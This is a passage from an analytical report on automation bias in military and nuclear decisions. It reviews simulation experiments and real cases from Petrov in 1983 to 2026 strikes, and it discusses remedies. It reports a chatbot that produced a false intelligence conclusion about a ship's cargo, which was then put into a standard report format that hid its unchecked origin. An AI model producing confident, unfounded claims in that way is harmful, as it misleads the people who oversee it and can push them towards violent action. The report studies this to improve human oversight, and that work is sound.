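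The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which of them helped. The ratings were an average from three language models of different families, not ChatGPT's own confidence in its answers. Because the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, the other models were not particularly likely to share them. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the physician would then see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

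## Experiments on military and nuclear decisions

Physicians and people solving puzzles often follow a machine's wrong advice, but they aren't deciding whether to use military force. A few researchers have studied such decisions in simulations, where participants identified aircraft, decided whether to launch missiles or responded to a warning of nuclear attack.

### Friendly or enemy?

The largest of these experiments covered about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked them whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten more rounds, most of which had three steps:

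1. The participant had seven or ten seconds to call the aircraft friendly or enemy. Some of its identifying features were partly or completely hidden.
2. An adviser gave an opinion. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.
3. The participant kept the first answer or changed it.

In the remaining rounds, about one in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answers.

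The advice was wrong about half the time, whatever the researchers said about its source. Participants couldn't find this out because they got no feedback after the practice rounds. Horowitz and Kahn measured reliance by how often people switched answers, which happened in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so people switched in up to 46% of disagreements.

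This much switching may have been reasonable. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task have good reason to listen to a well-trained adviser, and the switching rate includes cases where the AI was right. Participants who did better in practice relied less on the AI. Those with a perfect practice score switched after 18% of its recommendations, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

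Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as knowledge of it increased, because people who have learned a little about a subject often overestimate their understanding. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1. The estimated switching rate after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% at the peak and 16% at the top. The fall may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the 16% appears to be a prediction for a perfect score. The highest actual score was 0.86, for which the published coefficients give about 19%.

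A switching rate also doesn't show whether people were right to switch. Among those who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than introduced one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To look for automation bias, they counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

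| | West Point cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Men | 72% | 43% |
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Adjusted chance of switching when the AI was wrong (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) |

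The last row adjusts for differences in practice score, age, sex, and attitudes to and background in AI. These figures understate how often people gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it, since wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. If participants were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, the cadets did so about 11% of the time and the public about 35% of the time.

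Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were better calibrated. They think military education and exposure to AI may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. Another possible reason is that the cadets were much better at identifying aircraft and so had more reason to trust their own judgment. The statistical adjustment removes only part of this difference, because a score out of five is a rough measure of skill. The public sample also came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

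In the adjusted analysis, people with more knowledge of AI did not make fewer errors, which suggests that this knowledge didn't protect the cadets. But the analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a rise in errors followed by a fall.

Selection may also have contributed. The director of a compulsory course emailed 529 cadets, and 55% did not complete the survey. Those who did earned bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, regardless of how well they performed. A reward this small probably didn't make anyone more careful, but cadets who volunteer for a survey may be more conscientious than those who don't. Neither group was in danger or could harm anyone by making a mistake.

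The cadets also responded more than the public to what they were told about the adviser's testing. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing, while the public switched in 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues' summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the contrast between the groups is more informative than the percentages. The cadets' response was sensible, given what they knew. But the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one, and the cadets got no feedback that would have let them discover this, so the experiment can't show whether they would notice a trusted system starting to fail.

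Kahn and colleagues had also predicted that the cadets would show less algorithm aversion, but they report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure is doubtful because the AI was right in only about half of the rounds. The researchers seem to have counted nearly every round in which the AI was right and the participant didn't switch, which would include many rounds in which the AI had agreed with a correct first answer.

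Cadets have not yet commanded anyone, so experiments with serving personnel would be more informative. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 conjoint experiment by Paul Lushenko in the US military. In a conjoint experiment, people judge hypothetical options whose features the researcher varies. This method can show what kind of system people say they would trust, but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

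### When a robot disagrees about a target

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants had to rely on memory, whereas people identifying aircraft could compare the picture with a guide. Each of the 12 trials simulated a drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

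| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision about killing reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time.

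The robot's appearance and physical presence made little difference. A life-size robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it, and a plain machine that showed its verdict as text changed people's minds almost as often as a humanlike one (65% versus 68%).

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. Following the robot did make people less accurate. But participants never learned whether anyone's answers were correct, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. If they had been right about the robot's ability, they should have followed it.

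Participants might have become suspicious because the robot disagreed with them in half the trials. A robot that was right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the participant's, would disagree with someone who was right 72% of the time in about a third of trials. But over 12 trials, such a robot would have about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing six or more times, so even a participant who counted the disagreements would have had only weak evidence that the robot was unreliable.

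Participants were selective about which answers they reversed. Those who kept their answer after a disagreement had initially been more confident in it than those who reversed theirs (about 66% compared with 49%, on average, in the laboratory). Participants were also less likely to reverse a correct answer than a wrong one, and less likely to reverse a judgement that a target was civilian. Holbrook and colleagues note that the task doesn't resemble real military targeting and wasn't particularly stressful. They recommend repeating the research with military, police and emergency medical personnel.

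### A false warning of nuclear attack

In an experiment for an undergraduate thesis, 113 people took charge of a simulated nuclear crisis between the United States and North Korea. Their situation resembled that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 had to judge a computer's warning of an American missile attack. In each of five scenarios, participants had 105 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four scenarios, they learned what North Korea had done.

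Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments, supposedly from a language model trained on military data. One group saw reasonable assessments in all four opening scenarios, while the other saw a plainly excessive warning in one of them. In the fifth scenario, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

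| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth scenario |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI that had already failed once | 9.1% |

With 113 people, these percentages correspond to about 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. Reliable AI advice added about 23 percentage points to the launch rate, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 41 points.

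The AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that participants could see, which is a reason to give it little weight. But participants had only 105 seconds, which allowed at most about four seconds per indicator and left no time for the AI's report or the decision itself. Someone who couldn't finish reading had a practical reason to rely on a system that had done well four times, though four successes are very little evidence on which to base a decision to start a nuclear war. Participants generally launched when they put the chance of an enemy launch above about 61%, and the AI's estimate was above that threshold.

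The group that had seen the AI fail behaved much like the group without the AI, which is encouraging for training with staged failures. But the earlier failure was an excessive warning, the same kind of mistake these participants later had to catch. They may have become better at judging the AI's output, or they may have started ignoring it. The final scenario can't distinguish these explanations, because participants would reject a false warning in either case. If they were ignoring the AI, they might also have rejected a true warning.

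The thesis used a single test scenario, and 68% of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. It also had no group that received the same warning from a human analyst, so it can't show whether people were deferring specifically to a machine or to any adviser who seemed competent.

### Would a human adviser have the same effect?

Holbrook and colleagues didn't test a human adviser either, but two other teams did. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants switched answers more often on the advice of a human analyst than on that of an AI when both had undergone extensive testing and training. When both were still in testing, participants switched more often on the AI's advice. So they had no general preference for machines, although they seem to have expected less of a person at that early stage than of software.

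Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who worked on command-and-control exercises with an assistant for three months. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million.

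Each cadet made a choice, received the assistant's written recommendation to minimise total deaths, and chose again. About 49% of cadets with a robot assistant and 48% of those with a human one changed their choice. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their choice the first time changed it again. Several cadets in the robot group wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, but the group as a whole was no harder to influence than the group with a human assistant.

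The two groups were so small that a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected. There was also no correct answer, so a cadet who changed her mind hadn't necessarily made a mistake. She may have found the argument convincing, or she may have assumed that a researcher who asks the same question three times expects different answers. No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so it's unclear how many cadets changed their minds for other reasons.

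If people defer to a human analyst as readily as to an AI, they can still show automation bias, but its cause would not be specific to machines. Having a human analyst pass on the AI's recommendation would then be a poor safeguard, because the decision-maker would have no more reason to question it.

### Advice that people already agree with

National leaders seldom face a nuclear crisis alone, and they usually have firm views about the adversary before it starts. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, describe a workshop that the European Leadership Network, a group of past, present and future European leaders, held to study such conditions. The participants included former military advisers, strategic analysts and technology developers. They worked in groups through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times:

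1. with ordinary intelligence and diplomatic options;
2. with AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption added;
3. with all of these, plus software that warned them where bias might affect their decisions.

Participants said afterwards that people tended to accept an AI's output when it matched the group's existing view and to disregard it when it didn't. One recalled that the output "confirmed what we were already thinking". Participants also said that groups often followed whoever spoke most confidently, and that members found it hard to reopen a question once they had provisionally agreed.

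This is weak evidence because Pogrebna and Paul report what participants said but no measurements of what they decided. Every group also went through the rounds in the same order, so practice could explain any improvement in the third round. Still, the observation raises a problem for human oversight. If a group accepts only the AI advice it agrees with, the AI cannot correct the group's mistakes, but its agreement can make the group more confident in them.

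The workshop participants' account seems to conflict with Holbrook and colleagues' finding that most people reversed their answer when a robot disagreed. The difference may come from how confident people were. The people in that experiment were trying to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second and had no stake in either answer, while analysts who have spent years studying an adversary have a theory to defend. The workshop participants suggested that decision-makers who lack confidence may use an AI system as a crutch.

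### From a simulation to a crisis

People's confidence and the quality of their evidence probably explain much of the variation between these experiments. The cadets could see the aircraft and were good at identifying it, and they abandoned relatively few correct answers. Members of the public could also see it but identified it poorly, and they abandoned more. People who had only a fleeting memory to rely on reversed most of their answers. In a real crisis, an officer may have excellent training but poor evidence, and none of the experiments tested that combination.

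The experiments also gave participants fewer choices than an officer would have. In the aircraft task they had to answer "friendly" or "enemy", and in the nuclear scenario they had to launch or not. An officer can often ask for another sensor reading, telephone a colleague or raise the alert level without firing. Participants who followed a doubtful warning might have asked for confirmation if they could. In practice, though, several people may handle a warning before anyone acts on it, and each may assume that the previous one checked it.

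None of these experiments measured omission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this for the aircraft task, in which the adviser always gave advice before anyone could change an answer. The robot also always gave an opinion, and the nuclear scenario tested only a false warning. The results therefore provide no estimate of how often an officer would miss a real attack because the system gave no warning.

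People could also respond differently to a warning system that has worked for years than to one they have used for a few minutes. In the flight simulations described earlier, steady reliability made people worse at noticing failures, so the thesis may underestimate the effect of a long record of reliability. But an officer with years of experience may have seen false alarms and learned what causes them.

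Finally, every participant knew that nobody would die. As with the experiments on time pressure, real danger could make people check more or less, and reluctance to kill could be much stronger when the victims are real. Researchers can look for these effects in past crises, but they have no comparison group of officers who faced the same crisis without the machine.

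## What happened in real crises

Six cases between 1983 and 2026 show how people responded to a machine's output when lives were at stake. For each, it helps to ask what the machine reported, whether it was wrong, what contrary evidence was available, how much time people had, and what they did.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow where Soviet officers monitored American missile fields by satellite. His computer reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. The warning was false, apparently because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the flame of a rocket.

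Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He told them it was false, and later called this at best a 50-50 guess. In interviews he gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Colleagues who checked for visual signs of a launch found none. Ground radar showed nothing either, though at first that meant little, because missiles would have needed several more minutes to rise above its horizon.

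The warning system's count of five missiles was evidence against its own warning. Suppose that one in 50 real first strikes would begin with so few missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show so few. A count of five is then 25 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack, and the base rate already favours a false alarm. The argument isn't conclusive, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy command posts. Tension was also unusually high, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

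Petrov is a good example of not deferring to a machine, but the evidence doesn't establish that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, as popular accounts claim. He did not control any missiles. According to David Hoffman, who interviewed him for The Washington Post in 1999, the alert had already reached the general staff automatically. The generals would soon have learned that ground radar had found nothing, and nobody knows what they would have done if Petrov had confirmed the warning.

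### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

Some recent papers present this as a case in which people ignored a machine's correct answer. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system, identified a civilian aircraft that was ascending. The official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), supports only the claim that the aircraft was ascending, since the ship's recordings show that it climbed steadily from take-off. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that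 nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. People still had to judge that, and in his view the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14 fighter.

The crew's belief that the airliner was an F-14 probably began with a different piece of equipment, which sends an aircraft a radio query and receives a code from its transponder. The airliner replied with a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use, but at about 06:50 GMT an operator's console briefly registered a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had aimed his query at the airfield, and the area it covered did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried signals unusually far. The console most likely registered a real reply from a military aircraft on the ground,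 which the operator attributed to the airliner.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | About 40 | The military code appears once, and the crew label the aircraft an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Captain Will Rogers holds his fire. The aircraft is climbing through 10,000 feet |
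| 06:53 | 15–16 | The aircraft receives its last warning. Soon afterwards an operator reports that it is descending |
| 06:54 | About 9 | Rogers fires. The missiles hit at 13,500 feet |

The operator who reported the descent had a display that must have shown the aircraft climbing. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking his own display, and testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, not to data. Rogers couldn't see the mistake on the ship's large screens because they could not show altitude as it changed, and he was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people convinced of a story reject or misperceive whatever doesn't fit it.

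Other evidence suggested that the aircraft was an airliner. One officer had said it might be commercial, and the military code never reappeared. Airliners were far more common in the area than attackers. The Omani air-traffic centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July, while the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship was in February. But this airliner had taken off 27 minutes late from a partly military airfield, was heading towards a ship in the middle of a gunfight, and did not respond to repeated warnings. Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired.

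Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had so little time left. He also argued that nobody in a battle can double-check every report. Both men were judging their own forces, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible.

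Automation bias may explain the F-14 label, since the crew treated one momentary reading as a firm identification. It doesn't explain the altitude error, where people trusted one another and neglected an accurate machine. Algorithm aversion doesn't quite fit the altitude error either, because nobody seems to have looked at the reading and decided it was wrong.

### Patriot missiles, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence system, tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire at them with or without a person's approval. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and a US Navy Hornet on 2 April, killing the pilot. (In a third incident, an American fighter pilot attacked a Patriot battery that he had mistaken for an enemy one.)

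The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because its transponder had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and believed the missile was heading for them. Their own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they relied on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters.

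The base rate was the best evidence against the classification. A US Defense Science Board review counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks during the campaign. A fast-moving object with no transponder reply was therefore still quite likely to be a friendly aircraft with a fault. But the British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false ones, and that the machine's criteria for identifying this type of missile were too broad.

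Kahn and colleagues attribute the shootdowns to automation bias that the Army had built into its procedures. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and its training relied on rote drills, so operators learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required a person to approve the shot, and a person did. One researcher they cite concluded that a semi-automatic system operated by a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

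Trust in the Patriot missile system in 2003 has been attributed partly to its success in the 1991 Gulf War, but its record in that war was weaker than its reputation. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that only about 9% of Patriot's engagements there were backed by the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead. Operators in 2003 could hardly have known how accurate the system was, since most had never seen it face a real missile.

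This is the strongest of the older cases for automation bias, but the term describes the organisation more than the individuals. They had a minute to decide, with a machine's classification and no reply from the aircraft. If the classification had been right and they had waited, the missile might have killed them.

### Lavender in Gaza, 2023–24

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. According to the officers, the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred, found that about 90% were correct, and then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each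 person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

The army denied this, saying it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the requirements of international law and the army's directives.

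The two accounts agree that software organised the data and that people formally approved the strikes. They conflict on whether the software singled people out and on how carefully anybody checked. No public record of review times or errors exists to settle this. The six officers who chose to speak may not be typical, and the army has strong legal and political reasons to describe its procedures favourably.

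If the officers are right and the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people could have been wrongly marked. Twenty seconds would have allowed for little more than confirming that a target was male, which would have caught the mistake only when the system had marked a woman. That check would have missed a man whom the system had confused with someone else, or a relief worker whose movements resembled a fighter's.

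Even so, "automation bias" would be an odd name for this. The officers knew the machine's estimated error rate, so they did not believe it was always right. By their account, the army had decided to accept that rate in exchange for more targets. "Complacency" fits better, given the stakes, but it was a policy rather than a lapse by the person at the screen. If the army's account is right, the published facts don't show over-reliance at all.

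### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) instead gives the news outlet Drop Site's count of 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. The United States at first denied striking the area. According to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), an initial military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, which Reuters first reported on 5 March.

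Most of what is known about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which cites officials familiar with the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. As The Free Press Journal summarises it, the error developed over almost a decade:

1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the military area, and images from 2018 show bright paint and a football pitch.
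2. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes at the site, but in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database, which went on listing a military facility.
3. Before the war, planners had to prepare a very large opening assault quickly. They used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 data inputs, and the site emerged among the recommended targets for the first day.
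4. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed it. Such a review was not compulsory, and cuts had reduced the relevant team at US Central Command from ten people to one.

Zee News reports that analysts also looked at the building again after 2019 but did not correct the main database. So contrary evidence existed in at least two places, commercial satellite images and the American intelligence system. A planner could have found it in either place, but would have needed a reason to look.

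Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. If so, they made an omission error. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was responsible for the data, but added that users' expectations can come to differ from what a contract specifies. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one.

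Software can work as its makers intended while the people using it rely on a function it doesn't have. Nobody has produced evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and a planner working by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong label. The software may have contributed mainly through speed. Tasks that once took hours now took minutes, which left fewer chances for someone to open a recent photograph.

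The New York Times found that officials had relied on satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is puzzling because imagery of that age would date from around 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there. The reported age may be only approximate, or the officials may have had a poor picture. They may also have had a good picture and failed to recognise a school in it, which would be a failure of attention.

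The time pressure also differed from that aboard the Vincennes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but the school was a fixed site they had selected in advance. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is not the same as responding to an attack, particularly when a country chooses when to begin. The planners could have left any site they were unsure about until the second day.

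Automation bias therefore seems to be one of several causes, and probably not a necessary one. Hindustan Times reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House rejected the mission's findings.

The Pentagon's own findings could change this assessment. In mid-October 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest, although the inquiry had been almost complete for months. A Pentagon official said the inquiry was still under way. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the department to release the report.

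### The Chinese ship's cargo, 2026

A few weeks or months later, during the same war, an AI system's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing unnamed sources. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. A former official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* considered the difference small and described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

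The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) notes that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format. The report circulated across the military, which prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered where it had come from.

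The analyst and the officers who received the report all accepted the wrong answer. The analyst's mistake looks like a commission error, because the analyst knew the answer came from a machine and had the material to check it, although nobody has said how clear the manifest was or how long the analyst had. The officers' mistake is harder to classify. If they didn't know that AI had produced the report, they were trusting a colleague and an institution, not a chatbot. The case is the best real example so far of a professional format hiding the fact that the content was unchecked.

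How the operation was stopped is less clear than how it began. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information, while other accounts mention only "officials". None explains what prompted the check. If it was a routine step before any boarding, the military's safeguards worked, though very late, but if it happened only because one person was curious, the safeguards failed.

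Some of the story's most striking claims each come from a single source. One person called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. The claim that the episode almost started a war is also one person's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with a protest instead. Another source said that similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, which may well be true, but did not say how often, or how many correct reports analysts had produced with the same tools.

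### What cases can and cannot prove

People hear about these cases because something went badly wrong or nearly did. When an officer follows a correct recommendation, usually nobody investigates. Patriot is a partial exception, since the Defense Science Board also recorded that batteries had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it counted, apparently successfully.

This selection can make sensible behaviour look reckless. Imagine two units that each receive 1,000 outputs from a machine, ten of them wrong. The first unit follows every output and makes ten errors. The second rejects 100 outputs at random and follows the rest. On average, it makes 108 errors by following nine wrong outputs and rejecting 99 correct ones. A journalist who collects cases in which soldiers followed a wrong output will find ten in the first unit and about nine in the second, and may conclude that both have the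 same problem.

Cases of justified doubt are also a selected sample, since Petrov is famous because he was right. On the morning of 7 December 1941, radar operators on the Hawaiian island of Oahu detected a large group of aircraft. The officer who took their call assumed the aircraft were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, the officer was dealing with a new system and had a plausible innocent explanation. Finding out whether officers should doubt warnings more often would require counting both kinds of case, along with all the forgotten warnings.

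The quality of the evidence also varies a great deal.

| Case | Main evidence of what people saw and thought |
|---|---|
| Petrov | His own recollections, given years later |
| Vincennes | Recordings of the ship's data, and the crew's testimony |
| Patriot | Official inquiries, partly secret |
| Lavender | Six unnamed officers, and the army's denial |
| Minab | Unnamed officials' accounts of an unreleased inquiry |
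| Chinese ship | Unnamed sources |

The Vincennes is the only one of the six cases in which outsiders can compare people's memories with a detailed public record of the machine's data, and the two disagreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public the aircraft was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour, and outside its air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing, flying slower than that, and inside the corridor. Without the recordings, the crew's mistaken account might never have been corrected. Similar errors could be hidden in the other five cases.

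A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Patriot shootdowns show that requiring a person's approval does not always prevent a machine's error from killing someone. A well-documented case can also show where information got lost, such as the note about Minab in a separate system. But no case can show how often people rely too much on machines, or what the same people would have done without the machine.

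Two older mistakes, made without chatbots or software like Maven, offer a rough comparison. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav military agency. Their databases still listed the embassy at its previous address, and an intelligence officer doubted the target, but the strike went ahead. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese freighter, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks in a standoff until inspectors in Saudi Arabia searched it and found none. AI may have made the errors of 2026 more likely, or only made them happen faster, but these two cases and the two from 2026 are too few to tell which.

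## What reduces automation bias, and at what cost

The Patriot crews had drilled to react quickly, and nobody had to recheck the school in Minab before the strike. These cases suggest more training and more reviewers as remedies. Researchers have tested both, along with designs that make people think before they see a machine's answer. But many of the tests counted only how often people followed wrong answers, which isn't enough to show that a remedy works.

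### What counts as an improvement

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. An operator follows 855 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones. Her managers can choose between two measures, and either would cut the number of wrong answers she follows from 80 to 50. The first makes her more suspicious of all the machine's answers, and the second makes her better at spotting its mistakes.

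| | Right answers followed (of 900) | Wrong answers followed (of 100) | Her total errors | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 855 | 80 | 125 | 0.8 |
| More suspicious of every answer | 711 | 50 | 239 | 0.8 |
| Better at spotting wrong answers | 855 | 50 | 95 | 1.6 |

Here d′ measures how well she distinguishes the machine's right answers from its wrong ones. Following a right answer counts as a hit, and following a wrong one counts as a false alarm. General suspicion leaves d′ unchanged but nearly doubles her errors, because she now rejects 189 right answers. An experimenter who counted only commission errors would judge both interventions equally successful.

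Suspicion can still be worthwhile when following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. In this example, it prevents 30 commission errors but adds 144 rejections of right answers, so the harm must be more than 4.8 times as great. That is plausible for a recommendation to launch missiles, but less plausible for a warning of incoming missiles, since people may die if an officer ignores a true warning.

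Combining payment with immediate feedback improved people's judgement of the advice itself in the Wharton experiments, but people rarely get immediate feedback in a crisis.

### Warnings and instruction

The easiest measure is to tell people about automation bias. Skitka tried this with 144 students in the flight simulation described earlier, using an aid that missed six events and gave six wrong recommendations. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid against their gauges and map, and told the other two groups that they had to. One of these two groups also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with each of the aid's recommendations.

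On average, the first group followed 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Learning about the bias reduced commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary instructions. Skitka reports that the third group also did significantly better than the second, but the published averages and spreads suggest that this smaller difference could be due to chance. The "Verify" label made no significant difference.

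None of the instructions reduced omission errors, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same split when they published the experiment in 2000. A likely reason is that a trained person who sees a recommendation remembers to check it, but has no such cue to look for an event the aid has missed. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate".

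Skitka's report gives results only for the twelve planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the trained students became better at judging recommendations or simply rejected more of them, including good ones. Operators can be instructed before an emergency, but they have to make the checks during it, and an operator with two minutes may have to skip them.

### Practice with a machine that fails

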